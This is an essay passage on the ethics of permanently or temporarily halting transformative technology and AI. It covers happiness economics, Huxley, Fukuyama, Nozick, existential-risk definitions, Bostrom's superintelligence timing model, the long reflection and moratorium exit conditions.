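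### Does contentment need growth?

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin started a long dispute about whether economic growth makes people happier. He found that rich people were happier on average than poor people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier between 1946 and 1970, although their incomes had risen considerably. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. He explained it by arguing that people judge their incomes by comparing them with other people's, so they don't become happier when everyone gets richer together.

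Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that satisfaction rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income. The pattern looked similar whether they compared people, countries or the same country over time. They also found that changes in survey questions had hidden an increase in Japan, where satisfaction had seemed flat through decades of fast growth.

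Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in 2020 that studies linking income growth to happiness confuse short-term movements with long-term trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so over a few years it seems to follow income. Over longer periods, they found no significant relation between a country's rate of growth and the trend in its happiness. Incomes in the United States more than tripled over about seven decades, while happiness stayed flat or fell.

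In 2023, Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reported that for most of the more than 33,000 working Americans they studied, happiness kept rising with income, even at high incomes. Among the least happy fifth or so, it stopped rising at about $100,000 a year. But the study compared richer and poorer people, so it doesn't show whether the richer ones were enjoying their money or their rank. In 2024, Eric Galbraith and colleagues published a survey of 2,966 people in 19 small communities around the world, most of which had cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, similar to that in many rich countries, and in four communities it was above 8. People from different cultures may use such a scale differently, and people who have never had hospitals may miss them less than people who have lost them. Still, the survey is good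 evidence that a contented life does not require a high income or much technology.

A rich stationary society could be content whichever side is right. If long-run growth does little to raise average satisfaction, as Easterlin argues, the society would lose little by giving it up. If growth does raise satisfaction, as Stevenson and Wolfers argue, the society would give up future gains but keep the satisfaction it had already reached. Those future gains are also limited. If each doubling of income adds half a point on a ten-point scale, a society with an average of 7 would need six doublings to reach 10, by which point it would be 64 times richer. That would take about 210 years at 2% growth, and further growth could not raise the score.

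Recessions are a more serious difficulty. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues found in 2018 that people's reported well-being is more than twice as sensitive to a shrinking economy as to a growing one. Suppose an economy alternates between growing by 2% and shrinking by 2%, and that a good year adds one unit of well-being while a bad year takes away two. People then lose one unit every two years, even though their incomes hardly change. If the economy instead averaged 2% growth with swings of the same size, it would never shrink. The losses probably wouldn't accumulate forever, because people adapt, but a stationary society would need a steadier economy than ours or much better protection for people who lose income.

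### Contentment by design

A government that needs its people to be content may be tempted to manufacture their contentment. In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagined a World State whose motto is "Community, Identity, Stability". Its officials grow people in bottles for a particular caste, teach them in their sleep to like their work, and give them a drug called soma for any remaining unhappiness. One of its rulers, the Controller Mustapha Mond, is a former physicist of great ability. According to American Literature's *Brave New World*, a guide to the novel, he understands the value of truth but suppresses it because he puts the stability of millions above the intellectual freedom of a few. He encourages technology that maintains the existing order and treats pure science as a potential enemy.

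Mond also rejects Keynes's answer to the problem of leisure. He recalls that the government once put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour working day, which led only to unrest and higher consumption of soma. The World State therefore holds back labour-saving inventions to keep people busy. This fictional example shows how a government could use people's happiness as an excuse for restricting almost anything, but it isn't evidence of how people would really use their time.

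*The Scientific Outlook* (Russell, 1949; first published 1931) describes a society similar to Huxley's. Scientific experts rule the world and train ordinary children to be docile, punctual, thoughtless and, above all, contented. Workers have short hours, no fear of poverty and endless trivial amusements, and Russell thought they might be fairly happy. The rulers would be worse off, because they would have to sacrifice love and friendship to the state, and censors would listen to their conversations through microphones. He expected a life with pleasure but no joy to make them cruel, until the system ended in bloodshed or people rediscovered joy. He admitted that this forecast might be too optimistic, because drugs could make people put up with anything.

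Science would slow down in Russell's society without anyone deciding to stop it. The elderly heads of research would dislike discoveries that upset the fundamentals of their subjects. Young scientists would hide such ideas until they had authority, and by then would probably have forgotten them. Bostrom allows that a halt could happen as a side effect, and this is one way it could.

Both societies use transformative technology to remake human beings, so they are better warnings about how a government might produce contentment than about refusing technology. Contentment alone can't pass Rawls's test, because people who have learned in their sleep to love the rules have not accepted them for reasons of their own. A society that refused the technology for such conditioning would have to persuade its members honestly, which is harder but would give their support more meaning.

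### The last man

Fukuyama feared that even a free and prosperous society might become too comfortable to last. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), he argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, because it satisfies people's material wants and recognises them all as free and equal. By "history" he meant the long contest between systems of government. He took "last man" from the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who used it for a contented person who takes no risks and strives for nothing.

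Some people want to be seen as superior, and equal respect does not satisfy them. Fukuyama thought such people might fight against peace and democracy if they had no just cause left to fight for. His examples were the crowds that welcomed war in 1914 after a long peace, and the French students who rebelled in 1968 although they were among the freest and most comfortable young people in the world. In his original 1989 essay, he suggested that the prospect of centuries of boredom might start history again.

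Fukuyama's examples are weaker than they look. Historians have since found that many Europeans met the war of 1914 with anxiety, and the students of 1968 had real complaints, including overcrowded universities. Fukuyama also named several safer outlets for ambition, such as business, elections, sport and mountaineering. Alexandre Kojève, the philosopher whose ideas he was developing, thought Japan had lived at a kind of end of history for nearly three centuries, with its upper classes putting their ambition into the tea ceremony, flower arranging and Noh theatre. The long Tokugawa peace gives this some support, although peasants rebelled repeatedly and were evidently not satisfied.

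Refusing transformative technology makes Fukuyama's problem worse in one respect. By forbidding an invention that would change the world forever, a society shows its most ambitious members how they could become the most important people in history, and the ban could fail even if only a few of them tried. Selective relinquishment would at least leave them medicine, physics and space exploration as outlets, but total relinquishment would close many of these.

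### A world with nothing left to do

People in a future with transformative technology might be bored too. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that advanced AI goes well and that technology eventually solves every practical problem. Paid work disappears first. People might then spend their time shopping, exercising, studying and bringing up children, but effort of almost any kind would lose its practical purpose. A machine could choose furniture they would like better than what they would choose themselves, a pill could make them fit, a direct change to the brain could teach them mathematics, and a robot might be a more patient parent.

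Bostrom thinks life could still be extremely good. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, have richer experiences of beauty and understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could create purposes by setting themselves goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes would come from other people. If a woman's grandfather asked her to keep up a family custom in person, no machine could do it for her.

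Chess gives Bostrom some support. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and enormous numbers of people still play. But if a machine operates more safely than a surgeon does, she can't carry on for the sake of the challenge without putting her patients at greater risk.

In 2025, two AI alignment researchers who describe their views as conservative published a pair of essays against this kind of utopia. They argue that people's values conflict and always will, and that the conflict is part of what gives life meaning. A parent who won't let a child stay out late causes some pain, but the child also learns from the rule that somebody cares enough to set a limit. An AI system designed to remove every source of pain would eventually remove such limits, along with the loyalty and personal growth that depend on them. They compare giving humanity's problems to AI with letting a computer finish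 your chess game, which may save your pieces but means you are no longer playing.

The two researchers do not want society to stay the same forever, and they support the fight against disease. They think building AI smarter than people would be a bad idea now, but they do not rule out building artificial general intelligence someday. They would prefer AI systems that have definite duties and limits, and that help communities maintain their norms and settle disputes without removing every disagreement.

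The best objection from their readers is that people who keep norms that put them at a disadvantage lose resources to people who abandon those norms, however much everyone values them. One reader saw only three ways around this: advanced AI does not arrive soon, it arrives slowly enough for society to adjust at each step, or a single power enforces the norms everywhere. Conservatives do not usually hope for the last of these. The researchers replied that they were asking what future to want and had not claimed to know how to reach it. This is a fair reply, but it does not answer the objection. A worldwide refusal of transformative technology would remove the competition, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

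The argument about meaning is a stronger case for keeping real challenges than for avoiding transformative AI. People value the effort of training for a marathon, but hardly anyone values having a tumour. A nurse who learned that officials had held back a cure to keep her work meaningful would probably find it less meaningful. A society that refuses a technology that could save lives needs a better reason than its members' need for purpose. The danger that the technology would kill them or take away their control would be such a reason.

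Letting individuals choose their own challenges is not always enough. The two essays give the example of smartphones. Once most ten-year-olds have one, a parent who refuses to buy one seems strange or even cruel, and the child is left out. Some ways of life survive only if a whole community shares limits. This is a good argument for letting communities set limits together, but a village or a religious group can do that without binding the rest of the world.

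### Many communities and one rule

No single idea of the good life suits everyone. Mill's reader of poetry, Fukuyama's ambitious politician and a parent with a sick child want different things from a society. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether one kind of life could be best for everyone on a long list that includes Socrates, Moses, Picasso, Thomas Edison and the chess champion Bobby Fischer.

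Nozick began with a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world you liked and fill it with people, but all of them could leave and create worlds of their own. You could not keep them as servants, because they would go somewhere better. The only worlds that would last are those whose members can't imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Nobody can create worlds, but he thought that a society could come close by letting people form many different communities:

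- Each community may have strict rules of its own. It could ban private property or modern machines, for example.
- Nobody has to join a community, and anyone may leave.
- A central authority protects the right to leave and stops communities from attacking one another.

In Nozick's framework, people try different communities, and those that nobody wants to live in lose their members, so no one has to know in advance which way of life is best. Leaving is harder in reality than in the thought experiment because people have families, jobs and friends. Nozick also recognised that children have to learn about other ways of life before they can choose. The Amish are an example of a community that refuses a great deal of technology under such an arrangement, and most of their children stay.

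Nozick distinguished utopians who want to force everyone into one pattern of life, whom he called imperialistic, from those who want to persuade everyone and those who only want their own pattern to exist somewhere. Supporters of a worldwide refusal are imperialistic about this one rule, even if they are tolerant about everything else. If even 1% of eight billion people found the rule unbearable, that would be 80 million people. Nozick's framework would let them start their own country, but under a worldwide refusal they would have to stay and obey, and some would probably work against it. Huxley's World State is more generous in one way, because it sends people who think too independently to islands where they can live among others like themselves.

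Nozick's framework could still include such a rule, depending on the reason for it. The central authority may stop one community from attacking another, and Nozick also allowed people to prohibit some activities that put others at serious risk. If building advanced AI endangers everybody, a community has no more right to build it than to attack its neighbours, so the central authority could ban it. If the reason for the ban is that life without AI is more meaningful, it has no place in the framework, because the right to leave protects people who disagree about what makes life meaningful.

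Even a justified ban would leave some people owed compensation. Nozick held that people who prohibit a risky activity must compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. His example was an epileptic who is forbidden to drive because he might have a seizure. Other people are safer as a result, so they should make up for what he loses, perhaps by paying for taxis. A world that refused a technology could compensate a worker who would have earned more with it, but it would be much harder to compensate someone dying of a disease that the technology might have cured.

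Rawls assumed, for simplicity, that citizens enter their society by birth and leave it only by death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, since most people can't realistically leave, a government can't claim that they have agreed to its basic institutions by staying. It has to give them reasons they could accept. Under a worldwide refusal of transformative technology, everyone would be owed such reasons, because nobody could escape the refusal by moving, including the rich and mobile people who can now move abroad. People would keep the right to move between communities that differed in religion, government and most of their technology, but if they objected to the worldwide rule, they could only argue for changing it.

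## Would a permanent halt waste humanity's future?

Suppose everybody accepted a refusal of transformative technology, lived well under it and taught their children to do the same. Some philosophers would still put this outcome in the same category as extinction, because so much that could have happened never would.

### How a comfortable plateau can count as a catastrophe

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". One of his four classes of existential risk is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. Civilization can stagnate by collapsing for good, collapsing repeatedly,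 or levelling off before maturity, however pleasant life is at that level.

Ord's definition mentions only the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, he explains that humanity can lose this potential through extinction, a collapse from which it never recovers, or a permanent dystopia with little or no value. The last category could include even a comfortable plateau, because Ord allows that people may want the dystopia they live in. One of his examples of such a dystopia is a world that renounces all technological progress, which leaves it to be destroyed by some natural disaster.

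Whether a world that halted permanently would be a dystopia depends on the moral theory. An encyclopedia entry edited by Pablo (2023) notes that a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would see an enormous gap between a world designed to produce the best experiences and one where everyone lived like today's most privileged people. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord graphs how much value humanity has at each moment, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. On this graph, a permanent halt would be a plateau, which might be high by present standards but would never rise.

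### Counting the lives

A society that lasted 100,000 years on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, would include ten trillion people (1,000 × 10 billion), about a hundred times as many as have lived so far. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) gives the same figure for an Earthbound humanity that lasts this long, and much larger ones for futures in which people settle space.

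| Where people live | Future lives | Compared with the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, for 100,000 years | 10¹³ | the same |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 100 trillion times as many |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²³ times as many |
| Every galaxy within reach | 10⁴⁵ | 10³² times as many |

Newberry infers that the Sun, whose output is about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, could support about 20 quintillion people per century. He expects a civilization spread across the Solar System to last about 2.5 billion years. Even if the chance of this is only one in a million, the expected number of lives is about 10²¹, which is 100 million times the plateau's total.

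Anyone who simply adds up lives will conclude that the plateau achieves one part in 100 trillion of what was possible, so it is barely better than extinction. But the ratio matters this much only to someone who accepts several moral assumptions:

- **Creating an extra happy person makes the world better.** Someone who cares about the average quality of life has no reason to prefer 10²⁷ good lives to 10¹³ equally good ones.
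- **The value of extra lives never tails off.** If each tenfold increase in the number of lives added the same amount of value, the plateau would achieve 13/27, or 48%, of the value of settling the Solar System.
- **Distant lives count as much as present ones.** If people discounted the future by just 0.1% a year, a life 100,000 years from now would count for practically nothing. Most philosophers reject such discounting, because an illness is no less painful for happening later.
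- **Tiny chances of enormous gains should guide decisions.** Many people would refuse to give up a secure good for a one-in-a-million chance, however large the prize.

The answer also depends on how we define catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. A permanent ban on AI destroys whatever potential depends on AI, but it might raise expected value if AI would probably have killed everyone. On the table's figures for future lives, though, a ban that also ruled out settling the Solar System would raise the expected number of lives only if the chance of AI going well were below one in 100 trillion.

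In a 2025 essay, one longtermist (someone who gives great moral weight to the far future) applied this reasoning to AI. He compared extinction this century with a stagnant world that avoids advanced AI, lives much as we do for another 100,000 years, and then dies in a volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike. He reasoned that if the stagnant world achieves a billionth of humanity's potential and a good future achieves half, then stagnation and extinction are losses of about the same size. He concluded that a pause on AI is itself risky because it makes stagnation more likely.

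The weakest step is his claim that a future without advanced AI would stagnate forever. He argues that curing ageing, settling space and guarding against natural disasters all look too complex for unaided people, but complexity shows only that progress would be slow. A society that refused only advanced AI could keep improving its medicine and rockets for a hundred thousand years, about 400 times as long as the period since the industrial revolution began. Jones's work on population offers a better argument for his conclusion, since a shrinking population might run out of new ideas, but he does not make it.

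Unlike extinction, a refusal can also be reversed. The loss is complete only if the refusal lasts until humanity dies out, and the hazard-rate calculations showed that sustaining it that long would be very hard.

### Whose idea of potential

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to treating a plateau as a catastrophe. They point out that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress. They trace this to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that the best action creates the most total well-being (utilitarianism), that people should explore posthuman ways of living, and that the far future should dominate our decisions. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism,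 the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

Ord's definition doesn't name a particular ideal, but Cremer and Kemp think it implicitly relies on one, because nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without deciding what that potential is. They write that it is unclear why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality would find a long future without industry abhorrent, because "it all depends on one's notion of potential". They would study the risk of extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid, separately from the question of which futures are good.

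They concede that an unpopular moral theory may still be true. Their argument is about who should decide for everyone else when nobody knows which theory is true, and it is a good reason not to treat it as settled that a plateau would be bad. But the same argument applies equally to a permanent refusal, which would impose one idea of humanity's potential on every later generation, including any that wanted something else.

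A critic replied that a future without industry would bring back the child mortality of earlier centuries, when nearly half of all children died, and that this would be abhorrent on almost any view of humanity's potential. This is a powerful objection to accepting the loss of industry, but a much weaker one to halting technology at today's level. About 4% of children now die before the age of five, and in the richest countries fewer than 1 in 200 do, so a society that invented nothing more could still prevent most of these deaths by spreading the medicine it has. It could not save people whose diseases nobody can yet treat. The objection could regain its force if a society gave up all invention before it had learned to live without fossil fuels, since it might then lose its industry as well.

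### People who might never exist

Many people think that nobody is wronged by not being born. On this view, merely possible people have no claim to exist, and the 10²⁷ missing lives are not a loss to anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of future lives. A peaceful plateau would not cause such trauma.

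The view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse is attractive but hard to state without contradiction. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be fairly good, or could wait and have a different child whose life would be excellent. If adding either child leaves the world exactly as good as adding none, the two outcomes must be equally good, yet the second seems better. Nearly everyone also thinks it wrong to create a child who will only suffer, so defenders of the view have to explain why a possible person's suffering seems to count but her happiness doesn't.

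Someone who sees no value in creating extra lives could still object to a permanent halt. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that Greaves and MacAskill also argue from the well-being of people who will exist anyway. Ten trillion people would live in the stable society, and it would be a great loss if they suffered from dementia and cancers that they could have avoided with the rejected technology.

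A strict defender of the view can reply that a halt would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations no one alive would have existed without it. Those people could not say that the halt had made them worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The same reasoning would excuse poisoning the soil for distant descendants, as long as their lives were still worth living, so most philosophers treat it as a puzzle to solve rather than an excuse.

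### What people alive now would lose

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also argues against a permanent halt by considering only what would be best for people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the chance of it going badly is x, building it now gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

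Waiting may be better than either building it now or refusing it forever. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of delay makes AI safer, but it also lets people die who might have lived for centuries. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the present risk of catastrophe, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait at all. The formula gives these delays:

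| Risk removed each year | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

A long wait isn't worthwhile if safety work reduces risk quickly, because a short one is enough, or very slowly, because waiting achieves too little. The last column shows that if safety work removed a tenth of the risk each year, people would do best to go ahead while there was still almost a one-in-five chance that everyone would die.

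Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Valuing later years less, or disliking gambles with one's life, usually lengthens the best wait, while expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. Another version separates the years before artificial general intelligence exists from a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have the real system to study, so this version often favours pausing then for months or a few years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best date also differs between people, and is earlier for those who are old, ill or poor because they have less to lose or less time left.

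These results depend heavily on the gain of 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 more years of life instead of 40, the same formula, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, would give a wait of 11 years instead of 8 months. The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.8%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are not yet old. A rough calculation with more realistic death rates gives a wait of about ten years for a 20% risk and 17 years for a 50% risk, if safety work again removes a tenth of the risk each year.

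Progress against ageing without superintelligence would change the answer much more. Bostrom says that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, they might sensibly postpone superintelligence for 50 years. A critic complained that he never examines how likely this is. That likelihood matters a great deal for selective relinquishment, since a society that refused advanced AI but pursued medicine might still gain many of the extra years of life.

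In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. The paper still shows that someone can oppose a permanent halt without believing anything unusual about future generations, provided that superintelligence could cure ageing.

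### Whether a temporary halt avoids the loss

People who care mainly about the far future would lose little from a delay. The universe's expansion carries some galaxies beyond our reach every year, but Ord calculates in *The Precipice* that the annual loss is only about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. A delay of 100,000 years would put about 0.002% of it out of reach. Waiting that long would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by even 0.01 percentage points, as long as humanity survived the wait.

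The two arguments against a permanent halt allow temporary halts of very different lengths. Someone counting future lives could accept a halt of many thousands of years if it made the outcome slightly safer, while someone concerned with people alive today could accept only a few years, or perhaps a few decades, because nearly all of those people would be dead after a century.

Both would lose if the moratorium never ended, and Bostrom describes how it could become permanent. When the planned end date arrives, leaders may feel it is too soon and postpone it, then do the same at the next date. Each new group of leaders may also be healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks the danger is smallest when one company pauses to use up its lead, because the pause ends when a rival catches up, and greatest under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, which leaves nowhere for development to continue.

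### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for a temporary halt is the long reflection, in which humanity would stop to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. According to *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggested that this might take tens of thousands of years. MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million. Ord places the long reflection second of three stages. People would first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then reflect, and only afterwards try to achieve their potential. They would delay steps such as redesigning human biology, since a mistake there could shape everything that followed.

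Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection would require much more control than its supporters admit. Small choices, such as where people live or how they raise children, tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require supervising far more of life than preventing nuclear war does, and Hanson thinks only a world government could do it. People would grow used to a static world and come to see it as right. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever.

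Ord wants to avoid a world government and hopes for only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Commenters in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggest that a reflective society could allow many changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Hanson answers that almost nothing short of extinction is strictly irreversible, so the society would have to decide how hard to reverse is too hard. He seems right that a reflection which froze ordinary social change would be oppressive and hard to end. Banning a few named technologies would require much less control, but it would still raise all the problems of enforcement.

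Reducing risk involves choices, such as how much surveillance to permit, that already favour some values over others. The entry *Long reflection* mentions the argument that these trade-offs make it misleading to divide the future into a stage of safety and a later stage of choosing. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that anyone could start or sustain such a reflection and asks, in a passage Hanson quotes, why people who had spent 10,000 years on philosophy together would ever want to stop.

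### When to lift a moratorium

Whether a moratorium stays temporary depends largely on the conditions for ending it. People have proposed several kinds:

- **A fixed term.** An open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree on a similar limited pause, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Such a pause ends on time whether or not anyone has solved the problem.
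- **Evidence of safety.** The treaty that Scher's group drafted has a condition of this kind. Bostrom considers a rule that permits AI once it meets a safety standard, but thinks governments would struggle to write one precisely enough.
- **Agreement.** A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support.
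- **Wiser people.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a treaty of unlimited length. Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building it eventually, with help from genetically engineered geniuses. A society that wanted to avoid all transformative technology would probably have to refuse those too.

Safety tests may not settle the matter. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails any given test 20% of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would have a 33% chance of passing five tests in a row, compared with 59% for a system with a 10% risk and 0.03% for one with an 80% risk. Such tests would quickly expose a very dangerous system but would do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

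Agreement is harder still if every state has a veto. Suppose 200 states must all consent to end a moratorium, and each independently has a 90% chance of consenting. The chance that all 200 consent is less than one in a billion. If the moratorium instead needed unanimous renewal every ten years, it would almost certainly lapse at the first vote, whether or not AI had become safe. A two-thirds majority rule would avoid both results. But the outvoted states would have to accept the decision, and a government that expects superintelligence to kill its citizens may not.
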